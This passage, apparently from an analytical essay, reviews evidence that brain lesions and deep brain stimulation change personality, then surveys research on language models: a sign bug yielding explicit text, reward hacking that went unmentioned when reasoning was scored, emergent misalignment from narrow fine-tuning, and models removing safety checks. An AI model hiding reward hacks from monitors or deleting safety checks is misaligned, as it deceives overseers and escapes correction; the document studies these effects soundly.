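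Michael Ferguson and colleagues have applied the method to religious belief, and The Transmitter lists religious fundamentalism among the traits with published maps. Because such traits vary by degree, researchers can correlate each lesion's connections with the patient's questionnaire score. This design is better than simple overlap because every patient has a lesion and those with low scores serve as the comparison. But the analysis still relies on the same table of healthy connections, so a map of this kind needs to be tested against shuffled scores or randomly moved lesions before it counts as evidence of a religious network.

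The dispute does not affect Urgesi and Aglioti's finding that self-transcendence rose after surgery that damaged the parietal lobes, because they looked at where the damage was, not at what the damaged area connects to in other people's brains. Their result remains the better evidence that the location of damage can influence spiritual feelings.

### The same damage, different behavior

A study by Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues avoids much of the dispute because it tested whether lesions directly hit a particular bundle of fibers. It compared 17 people whose criminal behavior began after a lesion with 706 people whose lesions had caused other symptoms (described in Dolan, 2025, *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter tract*). The right uncinate fasciculus, which links the amygdala and the front of the temporal lobe to the orbitofrontal cortex, was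 damaged in 71% of the first group and 14% of the second.

This large difference suggests that the place of the damage affects the risk of crime. But 14% of 706 is about 99 people, compared with 12 in the crime group, so most people in the study with damage to this tract were included because of some other symptom. Lesions that cause mania also tend to involve the tract, as do lesions that cause confabulation, in which people produce false memories without meaning to deceive.

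The Spanish atheist who began to pray also had a thinner bundle of nerve fibers between these regions on the side of her tumor, so people with disturbances in the same pathway can come to pursue very different things.

The network in the smaller group of aggressive patients most closely resembled that of people with akinetic mutism, who hardly move or speak of their own accord although they are not paralyzed. Miller and colleagues suggest that the two conditions disturb some of the same motivation circuits in different ways. The resemblance could also be another result of the method's tendency to produce similar maps. If the resemblance is real, doctors could not predict from the affected network whether a patient would act too much or too little.

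In studies that select patients by their injury, most patients do not become criminals. Darby and colleagues cite rates of violence or crime of about 9% after traumatic brain injury and 14% after frontal lobe injury. The rate reaches 57% in some studies of frontotemporal dementia, but that figure includes shoplifting and traffic violations. Fox told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that nobody yet knew how well the crime network could predict behavior. Predicting a particular desire would be even harder, because these rates combine offenses as different as petty theft and murder.

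## How often does deep brain stimulation change personality?

Deep brain stimulation should make it fairly easy to measure how often a change to the brain alters a person, because hospitals know who has an electrode and when they got it. Researchers could question every patient before and after surgery, but they seldom have. Much of the evidence comes from case reports, and doctors are far more likely to write about a patient who suddenly listens to nothing but Johnny Cash than about one whose only change is a milder tremor.

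Case reports also can't show how common personality change is, because they don't count everyone who had the operation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have the operation, 10 of them change markedly, and doctors publish five of those cases. Readers would see the same five reports if only 100 people had had the operation. Estimates of how often mania occurs range from about 4% to 16% of patients, but there are no comparable estimates for personality change.

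### A large debate based on little evidence

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, argued that ethicists were treating personality change as an established effect of stimulation without good evidence. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found a growing theoretical literature that rested on few first-hand studies of patients. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, pointed out that only eight of the first-hand studies in the review (12.5%) gave significant support to a link between stimulation and personality change, and none of these had a control group.

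The imbalance has persisted. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 77 publications from ten years of work. Sixty-five were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and only two reported quantitative data.

In a study without a control group, something other than the current could explain a change in personality. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that patients may struggle to fit back into their families and jobs, or that relief from the movement disorder may expose psychiatric symptoms it had masked. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues, 2023) describes a French study of 29 patients that found such difficulties with family and work. Of 24 couples, 17 had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who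 had been working before surgery went back to work.

However, the sceptics' own case that such changes are rare was weak. They noted that the first-hand studies covered only 168 of the roughly 150,000 patients who had had the operation, and that only some of the 168 had reported a change. That would put the rate at about 0.1% at most, but it assumes that no patient outside those studies had changed. In an earlier interview study by Gilbert and others, 47% of patients described some estrangement from themselves. If that figure held for everyone with an implant, about 70,000 people would be affected, but this treats a small group of interviewees as typical, so neither calculation gives a believable rate.

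### Replies to the sceptics

Pugh and colleagues accepted that personality changes seem relatively rare, but doubted that trials could show whether stimulation causes them directly. They considered what doctors might see when switching the current on and off. If a patient's personality changes with the current on even though the treatment isn't helping, the stimulation is probably responsible. If the treatment helps and the personality stays the same, relief from the illness evidently doesn't have to change personality. But relief and personality change often come and go together, and then the test can't show whether the change came from the relief or directly from the stimulation. Researchers would need a comparison group whose symptoms had improved just as much by other means. Few such patients exist, because doctors usually offer stimulation as a last resort.

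Pugh and colleagues also thought that how such changes come about is less important than whether they should matter morally. That may be right for ethics, but the cause is important for deciding whether a local change in the brain can create a desire, because a man who starts going out every night once he can walk properly may have wanted to all along.

In *Deflating the deep brain stimulation causes personality changes bubble*, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020) summarized and answered other objections from Snoek and colleagues. Snoek's group thought the literature search had been too limited. They also complained that the sceptics had lumped together personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and self without defining any of them or saying what would count as a change. And they argued that stimulation could matter ethically even if it was only one of several causes.

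In reply, Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their search but insisted that interviews with patients and relatives cannot establish a cause. They wrote that if stimulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change, it is only a by-product. This standard is too strict. It would also rule out smoking as a cause of lung cancer, since some nonsmokers get the disease and most smokers do not. Gilbert and colleagues more sensibly proposed randomized trials that account for drugs, the severity of the disease and the stimulation settings. Until such trials exist, they recommend taking no position on whether stimulation causes these changes.

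### Personality, evidence and the burden of proof

Researchers disagree partly about what personality is. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a 2008 definition by Synofzik and Schlaepfer that includes sensory and motor processes. By that definition, every successful operation for Parkinson's disease changes personality, so the rate is close to 100%.

Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, use a more practical scheme with three layers: broad traits such as extraversion; goals, values and attitudes; and the story a person tells about their own life. They found little evidence that traits change after surgery, and little research on the other two layers. A new desire would belong mainly in the second layer. The Johnny Cash fan might have rated himself equally outgoing before and after his operation, so stable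 traits do not show that a patient's desires have stayed the same.

Doctors also use the term "personality change" differently depending on what they treat. Gilbert and colleagues describe interviews with 16 clinicians. Those who treated movement disorders reported personality changes, mostly temporary and often within three months of surgery. Those who treated psychiatric conditions did not call what they saw personality change, because the treatment was meant to alter how a patient thinks and feels. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* also presents such changes as a possible part of recovery.

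The two sides also interpret the same evidence differently. A patient in the French study said, "I feel like an electric doll." Some ethicists took this as a sign of lost agency, while the sceptics thought the patient was describing an altered body image. Snoek and colleagues replied that a person's body and agency are not separate. Gilbert and colleagues reasonably answered that only the full interview, or another conversation with the patient, could show what the remark meant, but this weakens their own reading too.

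The burden of proof depends on which mistake seems worse. Gilbert and colleagues worry that unfounded warnings will frighten people away from helpful surgery. But one caregiver quoted by Cavallieri and colleagues "had to learn the hard way about the side effects" because nobody had mentioned personality change. Doctors could avoid both mistakes by telling patients that some people's personalities change after the operation and that nobody knows how often this happens.

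### Two studies with opposite results

In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues followed people with Parkinson's disease at the Cleveland Clinic. They approached 58 consecutive patients rather than selecting people with something striking to report. Fifty-two joined, each with a care partner, usually a spouse, and 49 pairs completed the study.

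Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humor, kindness or independence. The patient and the care partner each rated how strongly the patient showed them, then did so again 6 and 12 months after surgery. Average ratings from both groups rose. A change counted as meaningful if a rating moved by at least one standard deviation in the first six months. By the patients' ratings, 23 gained on at least one characteristic and four lost. The care partners' ratings showed gains in 21 patients and losses in four. The patients' ratings included 38 gains and only five losses, whereas random noise would have produced about as many losses as gains.

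Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, instead asked 17 patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, to remember how the patient had changed since treatment began. They used the Big Five Inventory, a standard 44-item questionnaire that covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to be anxious and emotionally unstable), and asked whether the characteristic in each item had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Twelve of the 17 patients reported lower extraversion, 11 higher neuroticism and 11 lower conscientiousness. Thirteen relatives reported lower extraversion and 14 higher neuroticism.

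| | Merner and colleagues | Scharfenort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with stimulators | 49 | 17 |
| When people answered | Before surgery and 6 and 12 months after | Once, a median of 4 years after treatment began |
| What they rated | Three characteristics the patient feared losing | Five standard traits |
| Smallest change that counted | One standard deviation | Any imbalance between increases and decreases |
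| Comparison group | None | 15 patients with drug pumps, not randomly assigned |

### How the methods could produce the difference

The choice of traits explains some of the contrast. People do not usually fear losing their anxiety, so Merner and colleagues' ratings were almost bound to miss a rise in neuroticism. But this choice does not explain the opposite results for extraversion. Many of the Cleveland patients chose characteristics that overlap with extraversion, such as friendliness, humor and energy. Seven patients gained meaningfully in this category, and none lost.

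Scharfenort and colleagues' scoring exaggerated the number of people who changed. Extraversion has eight items, and a patient who answered "decreased" to one and "unchanged" to the other seven counted as less extraverted. If nobody's personality had really changed, but people answered "increased" to 5% of items and "decreased" to another 5% at random, about half of them would still count as having changed in extraversion. But random answers would produce as many increases as decreases, so they cannot explain why 12 of the 17 patients counted as less extraverted. The patients probably did feel less outgoing, but the scoring does not show by how much.

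Memory may have added to the effect, since someone who feels low today may remember being livelier four years ago than they were. The sample was also selective, since 30 of the 67 people first invited declined. Before-and-after ratings avoid the memory problem, but hope can bias them, because a couple who have gone through brain surgery want to believe it was worthwhile. Merner and colleagues think this is unlikely to have mattered much 6 and 12 months later, but they cannot rule it out without a control group, and the care partners probably shared the patients' hopes.

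The two groups were also at different stages of a disease that gets worse. The Cleveland patients' movement had improved substantially, while 7 of the 17 patients in Scharfenort and colleagues' study said theirs was worse than before treatment. Parkinson's News Today's *Lasting relief of Parkinson’s motor symptoms found with DBS* reports that INTREPID trial patients' movement was still 36% better after five years, but that the benefits may gradually decline. Patients rated in the first year may therefore be near their best.

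Fifteen of Scharfenort and colleagues' patients had no electrodes in their brains and received levodopa through a pump into their intestines. Ten of them reported lower conscientiousness, and eight reported higher neuroticism. Eleven relatives reported each of these changes. The disease, the drugs or the questionnaire itself could therefore produce both results without any stimulation.

Extraversion followed a different pattern, since the pump patients tended to see themselves as more outgoing. Medication might explain this. Doctors usually reduce dopamine drugs after implanting a stimulator, whereas a pump supplies levodopa continuously. If dopamine increases wanting, a patient on a lower dose might well seek out company less. But Scharfenort and colleagues did not record drug doses, and half of the pump patients had been on the treatment for six months or less.

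Another comparison suggests that a lower dose can't be the whole explanation. Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, tested 23 Brazilian patients with stimulators and 23 who took only drugs. Extraversion averaged 23.0 in the first group and 27.6 in the second, although the patients with stimulators were taking slightly more dopamine medication. Neuroticism did not clearly differ. However, the patients with stimulators had been ill for longer (17 years against 8.7) and were more depressed, and either difference could have made them less outgoing.

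Merner and colleagues' results are the more trustworthy for the first year after surgery. Four of their 49 patients (8%) lost something they valued, whatever the cause, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. This doesn't measure how often patients acquired new desires, because someone who had begun to gamble could still be kind and funny. Merner and colleagues also gave their patients standard personality questionnaires, but the article does not include the results, which would show whether extraversion fell in the same people whose valued characteristics grew stronger.

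### Changed or restored

Relatives can describe similar changes in opposite ways. Cavallieri and colleagues collected nine interview studies with 117 caregivers. One wife said, "In some ways I have got my husband back." Another said, "He's definitely not the man I married." A third spouse complained that the patient had been "always nice and docile" while he was sick but now wanted to go out and meet new people, like a young man.

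These descriptions depend on what people compare the patient with. Suppose a man's sociability was 8 out of 10 at the age of 40, fell to 3 as Parkinson's disease progressed, and rose to 7 after surgery. His wife, who knew him at 40, would see him as almost back to normal, but someone who met him after he became ill would see only a change. Merner and colleagues found that their patients' average ratings moved closer to how the patients remembered themselves, so the same gains could count as a change in personality or as its recovery.

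The choice of baseline also affects which explanation of a new desire seems right. If a man wanted adventure at 30 and wants it again at 60, the stimulation has probably revived an old desire or removed something that was suppressing it. Gilbert and colleagues describe interviews with ten patients who had developed psychiatric symptoms under stimulation, and with their caregivers. Some interviewees thought the treatment had brought back a younger, more energetic and truer self that the disease had taken away. None thought the patient had become a different person, but some felt that the symptoms had overridden the patient's control.

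Mania can make people feel energetic and confident, so feeling restored is not strong evidence that an old self has returned. One wife told interviewers that her husband, whom she called the Energizer Bunny, disliked having the current turned down and that his attachment to the energy was almost like an addiction. Pugh and colleagues point out that the effects of most drugs fade between doses, so patients can regularly judge the treatment when it is affecting them less. Stimulation usually runs all the time, so patients judge its effects while under its influence.

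Relatives are a useful check on patients' self-reports, but they have interests of their own. In Scharfenort and colleagues' study, eight patients with stimulators thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives thought the patient had become less agreeable. The patients may have lacked insight, or some relatives may have found it harder to live with someone who no longer depended on them.

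### A study that would settle the rate

To measure the rate, researchers would need to enroll every suitable patient at several hospitals before surgery and then compare stimulation with no stimulation. The INTREPID trial shows that this is possible. Its researchers implanted electrodes in 191 people and randomly assigned them to start stimulation right away or later. During the delay, both groups have implants, so a difference between them is due to the current or to the relief it brings. Doctors would have to keep drug doses the same in both groups, and the interviewers should not know who was receiving stimulation. Many patients would guess which group they were in from their own movements, so their hopes could still affect their answers.

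Patients and relatives should separately complete a standard personality questionnaire, rate the characteristics the patient values, and rate how much the patient wants to do various activities. Only the activity ratings could detect a new desire. The researchers should decide in advance how large a change has to be to count.

If 8% of patients lost a valued characteristic with the current on and 4% did with it off, the trial would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 1,100, is more than five times the number of patients in INTREPID.

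A trial that delays turning on the stimulator can reveal only early changes, because doctors cannot ethically leave an implanted stimulator off for years. The closest model for studying later changes is the two-year EARLYSTIM trial, which used scales for behavior, apathy and depression, according to NEJM Journal Watch. A similar trial with the fuller set of questions would show how often people change after choosing stimulation over drugs alone, which patients need to know when deciding on surgery. Like EARLYSTIM, it would not separate the effect of the current from that of lower drug doses.

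## Small changes to artificial learners that altered what they pursue

Researchers can copy an artificial network, change one thing in the copy, and put the same questions to both versions, a comparison that is hard to arrange with patients.

Most of the experiments use language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's parameters are the numbers that determine what it writes, and training sets them in stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting each next token in a huge collection of human writing. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers questions helpfully. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring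 answers more likely.

### A reward with the wrong sign

In 2019 a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a model to write the kind of text that people rated worst. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how it happened. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. People compared possible continuations, and a second network learned to predict their judgments. The score for each continuation was:

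score = predicted rating − penalty

The penalty is a constant times log(π/ρ), where π is the text's probability under the model in training and ρ is its probability under the original model. The penalty grows when the model in training favors text that the original would rarely have written, so it keeps the writing natural.

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, because it would have turned the penalty for unnatural text into a bonus. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself. The two reversals of the penalty apparently canceled out, so the model still had to write naturally. The table shows the difference with invented numbers.

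| Continuation | Rating | Penalty | Correct score | Whole score reversed | Only the rating reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

The team had told the human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

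A tiny error in the code had a large effect on the model. The team's training runs normally used two million practice continuations, and the reversed score shaped the parameters throughout. GPT-2 had learned from a large collection of web pages and could presumably already write explicit text, but this training made it do so every time.

### Training that scored the written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut, such as tampering with the tests that check a program. Google has analyzed a training run in which the scoring put pressure on the reasoning itself.

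Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run separate from any production model. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

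If the signs of hacking are proportional to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. Most hacks were still mentioned, but apparently in far fewer words.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions, but it does not show that the pressure caused the extra hacking, which might have happened anyway. Anyone who judged the model's aims by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less, although it was probably cheating more.

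### Narrow training with broad effects

A team that included Jan Betley and Owain Evans reported the best-known change to parameters in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

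According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers it proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave violent advice. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow task.

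The 20% figure comes from eight questions the team had selected. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the team had preregistered. In both cases, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded most nonsense.

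In the most informative comparison, the code was almost the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a security course. Training on these answers produced little broad misalignment, so learning to write bad code was not enough to cause it. The effect also depended on what the request implied about the person answering it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, slightly more so with the subtle ones, while training it on the correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained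 on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

Training on harmless data can make a model misaligned. In an experiment by Anders Woodruff, this happened to a model trained on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

The effect is real, but its size is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers gave the same answers to a different judge or moved the threshold. The security-course comparison also failed to replicate in a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters, and found misaligned answers in 1.8–5.2% of cases after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to misaligned answers, showed a small difference between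 the two at the first step of training.

### A rank-1 update

Fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's parameters or only some of them. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce emergent misalignment. The smallest they found, according to Wang and colleagues' summary, was a rank-1 update to a single matrix.

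A matrix here is a table of parameters that turns one list of numbers inside the model into another. In a rank-1 update, developers leave the original matrix W alone and add a second one built from two lists of numbers, a and b:

new W = W + s × b × aᵀ

The list a works as a detector. The model multiplies each number in its input by the matching number in a and adds up the results. It then adds the fixed list b to its output in proportion to that sum. The number s sets the overall strength of this addition.

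Suppose a is (1, 2), b is (3, 1) and s is 1. For the input (1, 1), the detector gives 1 + 2 = 3, so the update adds 3 × (3, 1) = (9, 3) to the output. For the input (2, −1), it gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the update adds nothing. For any input, the update can change the output only by a multiple of (3, 1).

Qwen2.5-14B represents each token at each layer as a list of 5,120 numbers. A square matrix of that width has 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 parameters. A rank-1 update to it needs only 5,120 + 5,120 = 10,240 parameters, or one for every 2,560 in the matrix and about one for every 1.4 million in the whole model.

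Wang and colleagues also report that their 14-billion-parameter models could reach 40% misalignment while 99% of answers stayed coherent. The 40% rate was the highest in their experiments and may not have come from the smallest update.

An update with few parameters can still have a large effect on the model's activity. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the setup with the earlier work's scaling factor of 256. The experiment shows that a simple change is enough, but it doesn't show that a weak one would be. Even so, 10,240 numbers leave little room to store a full set of harmful answers on politics, money and health, so the model must have drawn most of that content from what it had already learned.

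Raising the rank of the update sometimes made the misalignment narrower. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with updates of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. Broad misalignment fell with each increase in rank, almost to zero. This was partly because the higher-rank models answered more questions with code, but the misaligned share of coherent prose answers still fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. A higher-rank update may have enough capacity to learn the coding habit in isolation, while a lower-rank one has to rely on something more general. The pattern did not appear in the 14-billion-parameter model.

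### Adding and subtracting one direction

As a language model reads and writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space where some directions correspond to recognizable concepts. Wang and colleagues looked for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features from a very large set. Theirs had learned 2.1 million features from text of the kind used to pretrain GPT-4o.

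They compared the activations before and after training on bad data and picked the 1,000 features that had risen in a promising way. Then they tested each feature by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic-persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment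 in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Strong steering also made some answers incoherent or cut them short, so the team kept incoherent answers to at most 10%.

Anthropic researchers, including Runjin Chen and Jack Lindsey, used a simpler method in *Persona vectors* (2025). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers run the same model with an instruction to be evil and with an instruction to be kind, then subtract the average "kind" activations from the average "evil" ones. If the evil average were (4, 1) and the kind average (1, 1), the "evil" vector would be (3, 0). Adding this vector would push the model's activity toward the evil condition, and subtracting it would push the activity away. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along such vectors, which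 could account for their broader misbehavior.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read exactly the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. He kept the answer the same so that the effect of who seemed to be speaking would not be confused with the effect of what was said. He did this in four fields, including code, and found a shared set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

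When he removed these directions from the model's activity throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. He also added the directions to the original model at increasing strengths, and the rate rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%. Adding a random direction had no effect.

The removal result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model also completely stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The procedure may have prevented it from learning to give that advice at all, rather than from generalizing it. When Nadaf removed the directions after training instead, misalignment fell by only 36%.

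### How easily further training reversed it

Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time using secure code. OpenAI reports that 30 steps, or 120 examples, reduced misalignment to 0%. That is 2% of the number of insecure examples, although the model may have become misaligned long before it was trained on all 6,000.

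Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on an unrelated subject seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment but left more of the habit of writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

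Rao and colleagues saw what looked like an even faster reversal, but most of it disappeared when they matched the lengths of the safe and risky training answers. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and with the lengths matched, the researchers could make the model misaligned again. The OpenAI experiments used different data and may not have this problem, but a quick recovery is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

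A model's apparent recovery may also be limited to the questions that researchers happen to ask. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's parameters to remove the directions he had found, but the same amount of steering as before still brought the behavior back. He also cites work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies left misalignment that returned only when certain contexts triggered it.

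### A new motive or an existing character

A model that proposes enslaving humanity after being fine-tuned on bad Python code might have acquired a new motive. Alternatively, pretraining may have already taught it to write as many kinds of characters, including villains, and fine-tuning may have made one of them dominant.

Weakened restraint does not explain the results well. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can damage that training. But Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect when they gave their models a standard test with harmful requests, even though the models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It gave misaligned answers to 7% of questions, in a few narrow areas, but was not broadly misaligned until they trained it on bad data. Restraint may still make some difference,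 since misalignment was stronger in models without safety training in Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments.

Nadaf describes how a narrow lesson could bring out an existing character. Training may work as if the model were inferring who would write the answers it is trained on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a malicious author start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious author is twice as likely as a helpful one to slip a flaw into the code. Each flawed answer doubles the odds, so after ten answers they grow 1,024-fold, to about even. If the user had requested the flaw for a security course, a helpful author would be just as likely to supply it, and the odds would not change. The result would look much like what Betley and colleagues found, although training does not literally carry out this calculation.

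Alternatively, broad misalignment may be a by-product of training on bad code. Many behaviors depend on the same parameters, so adjusting them for bad code may also change unrelated answers, without involving any character.

Several findings support the view that the character already existed in the model. Adding a direction to an unaltered model is enough to produce the behavior, so the model must already have been capable of it. The reinforcement learning experiments also support this view. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned even though the reward was a single number for each answer and contained no example of how a villain talks. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

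Some evidence also suggests that the characters come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four openly available models and found individual features that could raise misalignment to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to those features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This link doesn't prove that the stories matter. To prove that, developers would have to pretrain two models, one with the stories and one without, and train both on the same bad code. Nadaf's directions can't settle the question, because he took them from a model already fine-tuned as an assistant.

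Li and colleagues make the strongest case against a general evil character. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before the narrow training could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterward.

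Different harmful datasets can move a model in different directions. In a study by Li and colleagues, a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets had brought out the same misaligned persona, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

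Li and colleagues' comparison with models explicitly told to be evil is less convincing. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness in those models was close to zero (−0.08), which they take to mean that fine-tuning does something different from a change of persona. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across the four models, and in one of them, Olmo, it was almost the same with the instruction as with fine-tuning.

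These results are stronger evidence against a complete switch to one evil character than against characters altogether. Fine-tuning might bring out different characters depending on the data, mostly in contexts that resemble the training examples. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while the model trained on code was more likely to mention a desire for control. No single feature matched the behavior of any model exactly.

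*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning favors darker characters and also damages the model's general ability to keep characters apart. After the training, models answered the same question less consistently, even when playing the same character.

Fine-tuning seems mostly to have made existing patterns dominant. The 2019 sign error probably did the same, though with far more training. But when a pattern that rarely affected a model's answers comes to shape many of them, the model has really changed, even if it did not have to learn the content from scratch.

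### Why harmful answers may not show a motive

A model with a motive should pursue the same goal in many situations, but most tests of emergent misalignment record a single answer to a single question. A model that writes that AI should rule humanity has not tried to gain power, and it might write the same sentence as dialogue for a film. Most of its other answers may be harmless.

The answers can also depend on details that should not affect an agent with a settled aim. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each question without changing its meaning. The average harmfulness score for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the tokens. Some of this variation is chance, because they averaged only 30 answers for each version and compared a large number of versions. But they could partly predict it from the model's activations, so it was not all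 chance.

Some apparent misalignment may be confusion. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human answers, its misalignment scores rose along with its incoherence. Among the models that stayed coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Automatic scores are also imperfect, and in Li and colleagues' study their correlation with human ratings was only about 0.6.

A harmful tendency can also be present without showing up in these tests. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Models they trained to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but were more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools they did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task.

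Removing a safety check comes closer to showing a motive than writing an alarming sentence does, because the model acts to get a result. But it may only have learned a habit of deleting whatever lowers its score. To tell which, researchers could give a model several ways to reach the same outcome, block the one it tries first, and see whether it looks for another, even if that lowers its score. It would be much better evidence of a motive than any number of alarming answers if the model did this in many unrelated tasks, and if subtracting one direction from its internal activity stopped all of these attempts while leaving its other abilities intact.

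## What the medical cases do and do not tell us about artificial learners

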